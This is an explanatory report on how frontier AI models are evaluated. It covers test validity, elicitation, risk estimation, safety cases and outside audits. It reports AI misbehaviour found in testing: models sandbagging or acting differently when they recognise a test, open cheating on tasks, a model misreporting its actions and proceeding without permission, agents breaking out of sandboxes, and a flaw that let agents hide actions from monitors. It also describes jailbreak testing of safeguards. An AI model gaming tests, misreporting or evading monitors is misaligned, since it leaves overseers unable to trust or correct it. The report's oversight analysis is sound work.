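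Longer tests are not always harder. Cisco, which sells AI security products, attacked 15 models with single prompts and with conversations. For eight of them, the attackers' success rates in the two formats differed by more than 15 percentage points, with some models more vulnerable to single prompts and others to conversations. This may be because a conversation gives an attacker more chances but also gives the model more evidence of what the attacker wants. If a developer reports results for only one format, outsiders have to guess at the results for the other.

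Thousands of simulated conversations are too many for people to read, so companies use AI models as graders. These graders may miss harmful content, prefer longer answers or favour models from the same company, according to Business Standard's account of the paper. A grader might pass a reply because it contains a warning, even though dangerous instructions follow. Anthropic recommends checking AI graders against human experts, and its own results suggest this is necessary. In an August 2026 test of how well AI models judge proposals for safety research, the model it tested agreed with experienced researchers only 60% of the time. Judging research proposals is probably harder than spotting a dangerous reply, but a developer still cannot assume its grader is accurate without measuring it.

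### External validity

External validity is the degree to which a result holds outside the test. In NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026), the researcher Alex Mallen said it is very difficult to ensure that results reveal much beyond the specific test settings. The Code suggests that testers document the environment, how it differs from the real world, and how varied it is.

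A list of differences is more useful if the testers also say whether each one probably raises or lowers the result. The replica hospital has no security staff who might notice an intruder, so it makes the attack look easier than it is. It also has no receptionist whom an attacker could trick into revealing a password over the phone, which makes the attack look harder. Nobody can add up these effects precisely, but a reader who knows about them can judge whether 60% is more likely to be too high or too low.

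Epoch AI, a research organisation, examined the tests that companies had used to judge whether language models could help amateurs develop biological weapons. It concluded that the tests were not strong evidence that the models could, partly because they arguably leave out physical obstacles such as laboratory work. Uplift studies in a laboratory would address this objection better than more exam questions. Epoch still thought Anthropic was largely justified in adopting stricter precautions, because the tests made the danger plausible even though they did not show that it existed.

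Making a test more realistic often makes it less precise. Anka Reuel, who studies AI evaluation at Stanford, told NPR that testing a whole system instead of a model, or many agents instead of one, adds many more sources of variation to the result. A replica with simulated staff, working telephones and several cooperating attackers would be more like a real hospital, but testers would need many more runs to learn anything from it. Realism can also conflict with safety. Ryan reports that Anthropic, after incidents of its own, paused many of the evaluations that give models internet access. A model without internet access can do less damage during a test, but the test may then understate what the model could do for a user who gives it access.

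### Models that recognise a test

Using test results to predict how a model will behave in use assumes that it behaves the same way in both settings, but a model that can tell them apart may not. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026) reports that when the evaluator Apollo Research tested Claude 4.6, the model often remarked that it was being tested. It did so often enough that Apollo decided its evaluations could not provide reliable evidence about the model's alignment, meaning whether its behaviour and aims match what its developer intends.

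A model may also recognise a test without saying so. To detect this, Anthropic had an investigator examine Claude Mythos 5.2 with tools that read the model's internal states, and then had a judge score each test transcript from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more means that the model internally treated the situation as a test and that this shaped a real choice. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that 43% of transcripts reached this score, compared with 36%, 35% and 32% for three earlier models. The post criticises Anthropic for saying almost nothing about the direction or size of the effect on behaviour.

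The size of the effect matters a great deal. Let *a* be the share of tests that a model recognises, *t* the rate at which it misbehaves when it recognises a test, and *u* the rate when it does not. Testers then observe:

observed rate = *a* × *t* + (1 − *a*) × *u*

Evaluators want to know *u*, the rate at which a model misbehaves when it does not recognise a test, because this is the best guide to its behaviour in real use. Suppose they observe misbehaviour in 2% of runs, and the model never misbehaves when it recognises a test. If it recognises 43% of tests, *u* is 0.02 ÷ 0.57, or about 3.5%, and a safety margin could cover an error of that size. If it recognises 95% of tests, *u* is 40%, and the evaluation is worthless. Anthropic's figure of 43% is not exactly the share of recognised tests that this formula requires, because it excludes tests that the model recognised without changing its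 behaviour. The formula also assumes that the model is equally likely to recognise every test. It may be better at recognising the tests that matter most, which offer a conspicuous opportunity to do something terrible.

A test can also make a model look worse than it is. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* describes a study of models with high rates of "metagaming", which roughly means reasoning about the test and its scoring instead of simply doing the task. These models respected warnings more often in real use than in comparable tests. OpenAI found this somewhat surprising and suggests that it depends partly on what a model thinks is being tested. For example, a model that takes a test for a puzzle might treat a warning as an obstacle to get past. Models that scored better in the test still tended to do better in real use, so such a test may be a fair guide to which model is better behaved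 even when it gives the wrong rate for each.

A model could also recognise a test of dangerous capabilities and deliberately do badly on it, which researchers call sandbagging. Kumari's *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable* summarises Anthropic's 2026 risk report, in which the company says a model might sandbag because a person told it to, or of its own accord, perhaps to improve its chances of release or reduce the monitoring it faces. Anthropic also concedes in the report that models may recognise tests more consistently than researchers believe.

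For these reasons, METR took some comfort from GPT-5.6 Sol's open cheating. OpenAI had caught and reported the misbehaviour, which suggests that it would notice something worse. METR says it could become more worried if future models misbehaved much less, since they might have learned to avoid detection. If so, a clean result is hard to interpret without other evidence, such as records of how the developer uses the model internally. Testers can remove clues that a model is being tested, but OpenAI notes that an environment that seems realistic to one generation of models may seem artificial to the next. Comparing behaviour in tests with behaviour in similar real cases, as OpenAI did, seems more promising, but it only works for situations that arise often enough in real use to study.

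### Reproducibility

Under the Code, an evaluation is reproducible if others can get consistent results with the same data, code, methods and conditions. Small changes can make results inconsistent. Ryan reports Anthropic's warning that results may depend on whether the questions are multiple-choice and on the order of the answer options. When an AI model plays the user or grades the replies, an update to that model can also change the score, even if the tested model stays the same.

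A reproducible result can still be wrong. If the replica used in the hospital test has a password in a text file, everyone who runs the test will get the same misleading score. Reproducibility does let outsiders find such mistakes, because they can inspect the replica and try the test without the file.

A published test can end up in the next model's training data, and the model may then pass because it has memorized the answers. Anthropic recommends fresh and varied test data, but a test that changes every few months is harder to repeat. Under the Code, a company can show reproducibility by securely giving the AI Office its test data, code, environment and elicitation methods, without publishing them. Independent researchers benefit only if the AI Office or the company gives them access.

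### Elicitation and the lower bound

The Code requires elicitation to be at least state of the art. At a minimum, testers must match both the skill of the people likely to misuse the model in the scenario under assessment and the conditions in which people will use it, including the software that companies already build around similar models.

The effort an evaluation requires depends on the misuse scenario. A gang that rents access to a model can write clever prompts and connect it to hacking tools but usually cannot retrain it freely, whereas a foreign intelligence service that has stolen the model can. The appendix does not specify budgets for likely misusers, but the Code's definition of outside attackers for security purposes describes a group comparable to ten experienced professionals who spend several months and up to €1 million on one operation. A developer that expects such a group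 to misuse its model cannot match the group's effort by having two engineers test the model for an afternoon.

Testers also need a version of the model with as few safeguards as possible. Suppose a model with its normal safeguards refuses 40 of 100 hacking tasks and solves 45 of the other 60. Scoring it at 45% means counting every refusal as an inability. If it would have solved the refused tasks at the same rate as the others, its true success rate is 75%, and a user who bypasses the refusals will get that level of performance. Under the Code, companies should give evaluation teams the version with the fewest safeguards where appropriate, along with enough engineering support to find refusals and software bugs that artificially lower the score.

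The teams also need enough time. The Code gives at least 20 business days as appropriate for most risks and methods, covering the time to design or adapt the test, debug it, run it and analyse the results. That is ample for a set of automated questions but tight for the uplift study described earlier. Even if all sixty participants work at the same time, their two weeks take ten of the 20 days, leaving ten for recruiting them, checking the replica and studying what they did.

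However long the testers have, they can try only some of the things that users might do. Bengio and colleagues point out that the worst behaviour an assessment finds can typically serve only as a lower bound on the worst possible. The reasoning is simple. If *T* is the set of situations the testers tried and *A* is the set of all possible situations, then *T* is part of *A*, so:

worst harm in *T* ≤ worst harm in *A*

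Testing gives only a lower bound on how badly a model can behave, because testers may not find the worst case. In April 2025, for example, OpenAI's evaluations reportedly missed how sycophantic GPT-4o had become, and the model went on to affirm unhealthy behaviour in some users, including self-harm. Testing versions without safeguards, giving the model tools and slightly altering its internal workings all raise the lower bound, but Bengio and colleagues say that no established method can give high confidence about the worst case.

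A result is a lower bound on a model's capability only if the measurement is accurate. A grader that mistakes a fluent but useless recipe for a working one can make a model look more dangerous than it is, and METR's figure of over 270 hours may well exceed what GPT-5.6 Sol can do without cheating. When the measurement is accurate, a positive result is stronger evidence than a negative one. A single successful break-in to the replica shows that the model is capable of it, while a better prompt might have worked even where a thousand attempts failed.

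### Safeguards under attack

If a developer decides that a dangerous model is safe to release because its filters will stop misuse, the filters need at least as much testing as the model. Under the Code, this testing must be broader and deeper the more the decision relies on the safeguards. Testers must consider whether the safeguards work as planned, whether anyone has got round them, and how likely they are to become less effective. Testers must also attack the safeguards, for instance by finding prompts that get past the model's refusals ("jailbreaking") or by retraining the model not to refuse.

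A test of a filter's strength is more informative if it measures how much skill and time it takes to find the first working method of attack, how general that method is, and how quickly the developer notices and blocks it. The share of attacks blocked is a poor measure because an attacker needs only one method that works, and can then reuse and share it. Bengio and colleagues cite a competition that found more than 60,000 successful exploits against the safeguards of 19 deployed AI systems.

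In February 2026, Anthropic set a goal of building an internal method for finding jailbreaks at least as good as the combined efforts of everyone in its bug bounty, which pays outsiders for finding flaws. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, the company compared an automated attack system with the bounties it had run on its biological weapons filters between April and September, and declared the goal met in October, ahead of the January 2027 target. The bounties are a good standard for the attack system because hundreds of people had competed for the rewards. The result is less informative about the filters, since it is reassuring only if the better attacker finds few flaws, rather than many that the earlier bounties missed. It also doesn't show that the system could match a state with a large team, the kind of attacker Anthropic eventually hopes to stay ahead of.

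### What a report has to disclose

Outsiders can check very little of an evaluation's soundness from its score alone. Bengio and colleagues want evaluation reports to state the system's version, its environment, the task, the elicitation procedure, what counted as success, and the assumptions that connect the observed behaviour to a risk. In 2025, McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues proposed STREAM, a more detailed standard for reporting tests of chemical and biological capabilities. They consulted 23 experts from government, universities, civil society and AI companies, and included a three-page template for developers. STREAM covers how a test relates to a threat, how the developer built and graded it, how hard the developer tried to elicit the model's abilities, how the model and any human comparison group performed, and how the developer interpreted the results.

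STREAM deals with chemistry and biology, but most of its questions apply equally well to the hospital test. A useful report might contain the following.

| Disclosure | Hospital test | What an outsider can judge |
|---|---|---|
| Threat | A gang with little technical skill | Whether the test fits the scenario |
| Version | The model intended for release, with its filters off | Whether the result applies to the product |
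| Environment and scoring | No security staff; success means copying patient records; cheating counts as failure | What a success means |
| Elicitation | Prompts, tools, computing time and attempts allowed | Whether a low score may reflect low effort |
| Result | 12 of 20, with an interval from 36% to 81% | How much may be luck |
| Human baseline | 6 of 30 novices succeeded without the model | How hard the task is without help |
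| Decision rule | More than 5 of 20 triggers stricter safeguards | Whether the result supports the decision |

Some details are too dangerous to publish, such as the questions in a test about nerve agents. The developer can still publish how many questions there were, who wrote them, how it graded the answers and how experts scored on them. It can give the questions to the AI Office.

Developers could publish their decision rules without revealing anything dangerous, but they do not always do so. *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, a post by the blogger thezvi, discusses a biology exercise in Anthropic's report on Claude Mythos 5.2. Teams had 16 hours to work on a task with the model's help. Graders estimated that reproducing their work without it would have taken 15 working days, up from 8.4 for an earlier model, yet no team's plan scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. In a scenario involving viruses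 that infect bacteria, 13 of the 16 participants said they could not have finished in time without the model, though this is weaker evidence than results from a group that tried the task without it. Anthropic decided that the model had not crossed its next threshold for biological risk. The blogger agrees but objects that the company never said what result would have changed its decision. A reader reassured by the low feasibility scores still cannot tell whether a 5 would have been alarming, or whether Anthropic would have found a reason to accept that too.

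## From test results to a judgement of risk

In the uplift study described earlier, 15 of 30 novices broke into a replica of a hospital's network with the model's help, compared with 6 of 30 without it. Even a flawless study of this kind does not measure how many gangs attack hospitals, how often they already succeed or what a successful attack costs. A model could double people's success at a task that no criminal has reason to attempt, and this would add almost no risk.

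Risk combines the probability of harm with its severity. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* therefore requires companies to trace how each scenario could lead to harm before they estimate the risk and compare it with their acceptance criteria.

### Following one attack

Suppose a gang with little technical skill wants to lock a hospital's files and demand a ransom. It has to get into the network, spread to the computers that hold patient records, and lock enough files before staff react. If it has a 20% chance of getting in, then a 20% chance of spreading, and then a 10% chance of locking enough files, it will succeed in 0.4% of its attempts (0.2 × 0.2 × 0.1).

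The study measured only whether people got in, and the model raised that success rate from 20% to 50%. If the model makes no difference after that, a gang that uses it succeeds in 1% of its attempts (0.5 × 0.2 × 0.1). If it also doubles the gang's chances of spreading and of locking the files, the gang succeeds in 4%. Measure 3.3 of the Code requires companies to model this path from capability to harm, and a company that didn't might not notice that it had tested only one of the three stages.

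The other figures come mostly from outside the model. Companies can look for them in incident databases, published research and interviews with experts. Suppose that 300 such gangs each make ten attempts a year and that a successful attack costs a hospital €4 million. Then:

expected annual loss = gangs × attempts per gang × chance of success × loss per success

| | Without the model | With the model |
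|---|---|---|
| Attempts per year | 3,000 | 3,000 |
| Chance of success | 0.4% | 1% |
| Successful attacks per year | 12 | 30 |
| Expected annual loss | €48 million | €120 million |

If every gang uses the model, it adds 18 successful attacks and €72 million of losses a year. But the table also assumes that the gangs' habits stay the same. If the model made attacks so cheap that each gang tried twenty a year, total losses with the model would be €240 million a year, even though the study's score would be the same.

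An expected loss can also hide how bad the worst outcome is. A 1% yearly chance of an attack that shuts down hospitals across a whole country and costs €7.2 billion also has an expected loss of €72 million, but few governments would treat it as equal to 18 ordinary attacks. Measure 3.4 requires estimates of both probability and severity, so a company should report a rare disaster separately even if its expected loss is small.

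### What a safety margin is for

Suppose the company decided in advance to accept at most €100 million of added expected loss a year from this scenario. At €72 million, the model passes. But that figure relies on a study of sixty people, whose best estimate is that the model makes a break-in 2.5 times as likely, with a 95% confidence interval of about 1.12 to 5.56. Changing only this multiplier gives very different results.

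| Multiplier | Successful attacks per year | Added expected loss | Against the €100 million limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.12 | 13.5 | €6 million | Under |
| 2.5 | 30 | €72 million | Under |
| 5.56 | 67 | €220 million | Over |

The model exceeds the limit if the multiplier is above about 3.1, which is well inside the interval. A safety margin prevents the company from releasing the model just because its best guess is under the limit. The model would fail whether the company required the top of the interval to stay under the limit or acted at a third of the limit, about €33 million.

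A bigger study would help, but perhaps less than hoped. With 600 participants and the same success rates, the interval would shrink to between 1.94 and 3.22, and its upper end would still give an added loss of about €107 million. A larger sample also would not correct errors unrelated to sample size, such as those caused by using a replica that is easier to break into than a real hospital.

Under the Code, the margin must also allow for the chance that the model improves after the assessment (for instance, because somebody connects it to better tools), that the testers elicited too little of what it can do, or that people get round the safeguards. The company should consider how accurate similar assessments have been, which seems particularly useful. If its last few estimates were all half the true figure, it has good reason to double the next one. The Code gives no number for the margin,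 which must be "appropriate" to the risk, but the company has to explain its choice to the AI Office.

Safeguards can lower the estimate. If filters stop the model from helping in 60% of attempts, the added loss at the top of the interval falls from €220 million to €88 million, and the model passes. However, one widely shared jailbreak would raise the estimate back to €220 million. Measure 7.3 requires the company's report to compare the risk with safeguards in place to the risk from the fully elicited model, so the AI Office can see how much the estimate depends on the filters.

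Under Measure 4.2, the decision to go ahead depends on each risk and on all of them together, because ten risks that each fall just under a limit may be too much in combination. The company must also act in advance if it can foresee that a risk will soon become unacceptable. It must tell the AI Office which foreseeable changes would undermine its reasoning, such as a doubling in the number of gangs in this example.

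### Capability thresholds or risk estimates

At the point of decision, the companies' own safety policies usually rely on capability thresholds instead of this arithmetic. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets two thresholds. A model with "High" capability could amplify existing routes to severe harm, and one with "Critical" capability could open up new ones. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* itself requires sufficient safeguards before deployment for a High model, and during development as well for a Critical model. A group of senior staff, the Safety Advisory Group, recommends safeguards, and the company's leadership can accept or reject the recommendation. A board committee oversees the decisions.

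A practical advantage of thresholds is that testers can observe whether a model has crossed one. If stricter safeguards apply once 40% of novices can break into the replica, the study's 50% result triggers them, and nobody has to guess how many gangs there are or argue about the number just before a release.

An explicit estimate accounts for factors that a threshold ignores. If every hospital in Europe fixed the weakness that the novices exploited, the risk would fall sharply, but a model that could break into the old replica would still be over the threshold. An estimate also lets people see which assumption they disagree about. A critic who thinks there are 3,000 gangs rather than 300 can enter that number and get an added loss of €720 million.

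Many of the inputs to a risk estimate are guesses, and a company that wants a particular answer can choose guesses that produce it. This is a serious problem, but thresholds do not avoid it. Whoever set the threshold at 40% must have had some view of how much harm a model would do at that level, and outsiders cannot dispute that view if it is not written down. A sensible compromise is to use estimates to set the thresholds, well before there is a model to release, and then use the thresholds to decide. The Code permits this. Its tiers must refer to capabilities but may also include risk estimates, and companies have to produce an estimate in any case.

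Neither method works if it is based only on capability. In September 2026, OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra because of how the model tended to behave. According to the reasons thezvi quotes in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, it was less honest than its predecessor about which actions it had taken, and it pushed ahead with tasks without asking for permission. A model can get worse in these ways without becoming more capable, so a company that checked only capability thresholds could have released Astra.

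There is no settled method for turning test results into a judgement of risk. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) identifies unresolved problems at each stage of the risk management process, including how to judge severity and likelihood, how to determine which risks are acceptable, and how to decide on deployment. It sorts the problems into three kinds: those where there is no scientific consensus, those where AI companies' practices conflict with established risk management, and those where people agree on what to do but do not do it.

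The hospital example has all of these. Nobody has shown how well success in a replica predicts success against real hospitals, which is a gap in the science. Safety standards in other industries define risk by the probability and severity of harm, so a policy based only on capability fits badly with them. As for practice, Ziosi and colleagues report that most organisations do not systematically list the ways people could misuse their systems. A company cannot estimate the risk of a scenario it never wrote down. Ziosi and colleagues deliberately propose no solutions, and they warn that a stage may have few listed problems only because researchers understand it too poorly to describe them.

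### Safety cases

A safety case is an argument that a system is safe enough for a given use. It breaks a main claim into smaller claims and gives evidence for each. For the hospital scenario, the main claim might be that selling access to the model will add no more than €100 million a year to expected losses. Three smaller claims would support it: the model makes a break-in at most 5.56 times as likely, the filters stop it from helping in 60% of attempts, and the company will notice and fix any jailbreak before many gangs use it.

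Laying out the argument shows how much the conclusion depends on each claim. If the company is 95% sure of each of the three claims, and they are independent, it should be only about 86% sure that all three are true. The Code requires a similar argument before release, in a report that must include a detailed justification for accepting the risks and the conditions under which that justification would fail.

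The idea of a safety case comes from older industries. After an explosion on the Piper Alpha oil platform killed 167 people in 1988, Britain began requiring offshore operators to produce safety cases. But a safety case can be badly flawed. In 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. An official review found that the people who prepared its safety case had assumed from the start that the aircraft was safe, because it had flown successfully for some thirty years. People who have to argue that a system is safe tend to look for evidence that it is, so it helps to give someone else the job of attacking their argument.

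OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (18 November 2026) describes how the company now uses safety cases and what evidence it wants before a model moves from one stage to the next. A model starts in research, then goes to OpenAI's employees for practical work, and finally to the public. Each move requires a safety review of both the model and its safeguards.

OpenAI is least sure of a model's alignment during research, so at that stage it relies mainly on monitoring and on sandboxes (closed-off computing environments). It trains frontier models without live internet access. To test the sandboxes, it has teams of its strongest models try to escape, reach the internet or contact agents they should be isolated from. It also tests "monitorability", meaning how reliably a monitor can detect mistakes or unsafe behaviour from a model's reasoning and actions. For example, a model that cheats is easier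 to monitor if it writes down its intention first.

Once employees start using a model, it may have access to the internet and the company's messages and code, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, a Chinese news summary of the same post. OpenAI then relies more on the model's alignment, real-time monitoring and controls in the surrounding software, and watches for attempts to evade restrictions or leak data. Alignment and these controls remain important after public release, when the model may run on a customer's own computer.

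It makes sense to change the evidence when the protection changes. Proof that a sandbox is strong is nearly worthless once the model is outside it. OpenAI also uses several layers of protection so that the others still work if one fails, but the benefit depends on whether the layers fail separately. If each of three layers misses one dangerous action in ten, one in a thousand gets past all three when their failures are independent, but one in ten does when the same trick defeats every layer.

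OpenAI has already had to revise its assumptions. In July 2026, its agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, and the company concluded that it could not rely on sandboxes alone. On 20 September, a model in training got limited internet access through a faulty network setting. IT之家 reports that OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days, and that a new "Control Room" can halt a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order to stop. A good safety case would have listed "a model in training cannot reach the internet" as a claim, so that when it proved false, everyone would have known what else was in doubt.

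### What outsiders can check

OpenAI's leaders still decide whether the company's safety cases are good enough. In a statement on AI policy, OpenAI acknowledged that "frontier laboratories largely set their own rules for managing frontier risks" and called for independent verification.

Outsiders' ability to verify a company's claims depends on the access it gives them. With ordinary customer access, they can show that a model does something dangerous. To check a claim that it can't, they need the same unfiltered version of the model and as much computing time as the company's own testers. They need the company's monitoring records to check a claim that a model has never tried to escape from a sandbox. To find out whether the company follows its own rules, they need records of its decisions and the freedom to talk to staff.

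The Code requires companies to give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access, after release, to the most capable version on the market, the version with the fewest safeguards, and the models' step-by-step reasoning where available. This does not apply to models that are no riskier than a safe reference model. A company may not train on the evaluators' tests without permission or retaliate against evaluators who follow the rules, and it can normally delay publication by at most 30 business days. These terms are generous for testing models but do not let evaluators inspect the company.

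Brundage and colleagues want auditors to do that too. The auditors would see training processes, records of how the company allocates computing power, and governance documents, and would interview staff. They would choose their own tests instead of repeating the company's. A new release or a software change can make a finding obsolete within days, so each finding would state the conditions under which it holds and would lapse when those conditions are no longer met.

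The paper's four AI Assurance Levels describe how much trust a reader still has to place in the company. At AAL-1, auditors spend a limited time on a particular system and rely heavily on what the company tells them. This is the best of current practice, and the paper recommends it as a minimum for frontier AI. At AAL-2, which the paper recommends as a near-term goal for the leading companies, auditors see more non-public information, depend less on the company's statements and look at risks across the whole organisation. AAL-3 removes further assumptions. At AAL-4, auditors check continuously and can rule out significant deception by the company. Neither of these last two levels is feasible yet.

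The levels are useful because a clean audit can mean very different things. An AAL-1 audit that finds no problem with the hospital model shows that the model did well on certain tests, provided the company supplied the right version and honest records. It does not show whether the company is using a more dangerous model internally.

### OpenAI's embedded assessors

In September 2026, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised independent evaluators "employee-like access" to the company. On 16 November, OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that, depending on what each evaluation needs, the evaluators can get model checkpoints (saved versions from different points in training), source code, training data and monitoring systems, and can talk to researchers. The details come mainly from the announcements that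 thezvi quotes in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*.

| Assessor | Subject | Terms |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could covertly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would detect it | Six people for four months; two public reports |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning (training by reward), including failures its own tests missed | METR sets priorities within that run; a second assessment, of monitoring, awaits agreement on scope |
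| Transluce | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests | Six weeks, with about eight more planned for early 2027; no public results about internal-only models |
| Goodfire | The internal workings of models during training | Mainly for OpenAI's researchers, though Goodfire will publish some findings |

Apollo's assignment is close to an audit of a safety case. It will assess four claims: that training did not reward subversion, that strong tests do not provoke it, that models have not attempted it during internal use, and that OpenAI would be able to detect the reasoning behind it. The claim about detection matters most because, if OpenAI cannot detect subversion, its records will show no attempts even if some occurred.

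On the paper's scale, these agreements seem to combine some of the access of AAL-2 with the narrow scope of AAL-1. Apollo and METR will see far more than customers do. But thezvi points out that none of the four assessments checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments, which would be a large part of the purpose of a company-wide audit.

### Do companies act on the findings?

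An outside evaluation reduces risk only if somebody acts on it. The Belfer Center's *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?*, published in November 2026, covers 449 evaluation reports from March 2023 to August 2026. The reports contained 1,120 findings about frontier models. The study classified 211 of these as evidence of a possible safety hazard in a particular company's models, and 179 of those met its criteria for significant risk.

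For 154 of the 179, or 86%, the researchers found no specific and proportionate public response from the company. A response counted only if it was a definite step, such as a new safeguard or a restriction on access, and the company publicly linked it to the finding. They also found some effect on government policy for 40 of the 211 findings, or 19%, but only one case involved binding action.

Companies may have dealt with some of the 86% of warnings that received no public response. A company would count as not responding if it quietly fixed a fault, or if it had already found the fault and did not credit the outsiders. If companies secretly dealt with half of those 154 warnings, 43% of all the warnings would be left unaddressed. The true figure could be lower or higher, and nobody outside the companies can work it out, which is a good reason to want public responses.

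In some cases, testing did lead to changes. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes how a US government team found two new vulnerabilities in ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates a computer for its user. When combined with a trick that hijacks the agent, these vulnerabilities gave an attacker control about half the time. OpenAI says its work with the American and British institutes improved security.

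Even then, outsiders may have to take the company's word that it has fixed a flaw. In a pilot from 21 July to 11 August 2026, the nonprofits METR and Redwood Research found a flaw that could have let OpenAI's agents hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI told the nonprofits it had patched every vulnerability that affected its production safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes, according to The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review*. The Belfer researchers recommend formal procedures for responding to findings, verifying repairs and following up, modelled on those for food, drugs, energy, transport and finance.

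### Independence, money and secrecy

Critics of the November agreements object mainly to OpenAI's control over them. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) complains that in many cases the company can approve the members of the research teams and choose which staff they meet. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, told WXPR that only two of the assessors seem able to talk to employees, and that none can read the company's internal messages (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). She said employees help outsiders find their blind spots. According to thezvi, three safety researchers OpenAI recently dismissed see the announcement as a retreat from Altman's promise.

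OpenAI replies that no standards for embedded assessment exist yet and that it expects to deepen its relationships with assessors over time. Assessors can ask to speak to employees not on the approved list. Lama Ahmad, who leads this work at OpenAI, says the company is giving assessors access to the sensitive tools and models that matter most for the claims under assessment. That may well be true, and the assessors could learn a great deal. But if OpenAI chooses both the claims and the access, the assessors are least likely to find the problems that OpenAI has not thought of.

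Access is also of limited use without time to analyse the material. The outside researchers who investigated the Hugging Face incident spent six days on site and had so much material that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents. One of the researchers, Ryan Greenblatt, said the agents' work was often wrong, overconfident or missing key details, according to Mother Jones.

Payment creates a different problem, because an auditor who depends on a company's fees has a reason not to upset it. thezvi thinks Goodfire's role looks much like contract work, and mentions a report that OpenAI had considered buying the firm for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. Companies pay their financial auditors too, but those auditors work under professional rules, and AI assessors have few such rules. Brundage and colleagues propose compulsory disclosure of financial ties, standard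 contracts so that companies cannot shop around for a lenient auditor, and waiting periods for people who move between auditing and industry. They also want urgent work on payment arrangements that make auditors less dependent on the companies they audit. For example, companies could pay into a common fund and a regulator could choose the auditor.

Companies worry that people working inside their offices could take secrets to rivals. In the summer pilot, the outside researchers used OpenAI's own devices, which never left the premises. They agreed to publish only a broad summary of a 61-page report, gave OpenAI the right to remove sensitive information, and could not independently disclose what it had removed. Apollo has better terms, under which OpenAI may ask it to remove confidential evidence but may not suppress a finding just because it is unfavourable. Apollo can also explain how the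 removals affect its conclusions. It cannot publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it by other means, but it can say when OpenAI has refused to confirm something.

A reader of such a report will know that something is missing but not how much it matters. A regulator who can see the missing part could judge its importance without revealing secrets to competitors. Under the Code, the AI Office receives each company's report with no redactions except those that national security law requires, and outside evaluators can tell the Office directly what access they had.

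## When two systems are comparable in capability

A full assessment takes weeks of testing, outside evaluators and a long report to the AI Office. A company that has done all this for one model may reasonably ask whether it has to repeat it for a nearly identical one. Suppose Birch's developer trains a cheaper version, Birch Lite, with the same design and the same filters. If Birch's risk is acceptable and Birch Lite is no more dangerous, then Birch Lite's risk is acceptable too. This argument is valid, but both premises are hard to prove.

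### The Code's rule

The Code allows this argument for one kind of risk at a time, so Birch could be a safe reference model for cyber-attacks but not for biological weapons. Appendix 2 sets three conditions for the reference:

- It was on the market before the Commission published the Code on 10 July 2025, or it has completed the full assessment with an acceptable result and the AI Office has received its report.
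- The company knows enough about its design, capabilities, propensities, tools and safeguards. The Code assumes this for the company's own models, and for any other model if the company has everything it would need to assess it fully, including the parameters.
- There are no other reasonable grounds to believe that its risk is unacceptable.

The new model is then "similarly safe or safer" if it meets three conditions of its own:

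- The company foresees no materially different way in which the new model could cause this kind of harm.
- On every relevant benchmark, the new model scores no higher than the reference, "within a negligible margin of error". The company may disregard a minor gain in capability that does not materially increase the risk.
- The company knows of no difference between the models that could foreseeably make the new one materially more dangerous, and has no other reason to think that it is.

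The company must also leave a wide enough safety margin for measurement error and for anything it does not know about the reference.

A model that passes needs no independent outside evaluation before release. Its developer need not give outside evaluators free access afterwards, or publish a summary of the model's report. If the model passes for every risk the developer has identified, the developer can also skip the six-monthly updates that the Code requires for a developer's most capable models. A developer whose models all pass need not publish a summary of its safety framework.

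The company still has to evaluate the model itself, estimate the risk, decide whether it is acceptable and report to the AI Office, and the report must explain how both models meet their conditions. Samwald and colleagues also mention "reduced" parts of the full assessment but don't say which parts a company may reduce. The main benefit to the company is less outside scrutiny. This is a little worrying, because the company makes the comparison itself, and outside evaluators are the people most likely to notice if it is wrong.

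Suppose somebody discovers a year later that Birch readily helps people plan attacks on water supplies. Birch loses its status as a reference, and the developer has six months either to find another reference for Birch Lite or to complete everything it skipped. Birch Lite probably has the same flaw, since the developer chose Birch as the reference because the two models were similar. Switching to another reference should not solve the problem, because the flaw would then be a known difference between Birch Lite and the new reference. During those six months, the developer must still update its report if a serious incident involving a similar model undermines its reasoning, and it may not carry on as before once it finds the risk unacceptable.

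### Failing to find a difference

The benchmark condition sounds like the easiest to check. Suppose a benchmark draws questions about hacking from a large pool, and each model answers its own random selection of 200. Birch gets 60% right and Birch Lite gets 64%. With an average score of 62%, the standard error of the difference is:

√(2 × 0.62 × 0.38 ÷ 200) ≈ 0.049, or 4.9 percentage points

The observed difference of 4 points is smaller than one standard error, so it could easily be due to chance. Its 95% confidence interval runs from about −5.5 to 13.5 points. The developer can truthfully report no significant difference, but that does not show that the models are equal, because the result is also compatible with Birch Lite being 13 points better at hacking.

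If "no significant difference" were enough to call two systems comparable, a worse test would make it easier for a company to do so. If each system answered only 20 questions, Birch could get 12 right and Birch Lite 16, and the gap of 20 percentage points would still not be statistically significant.

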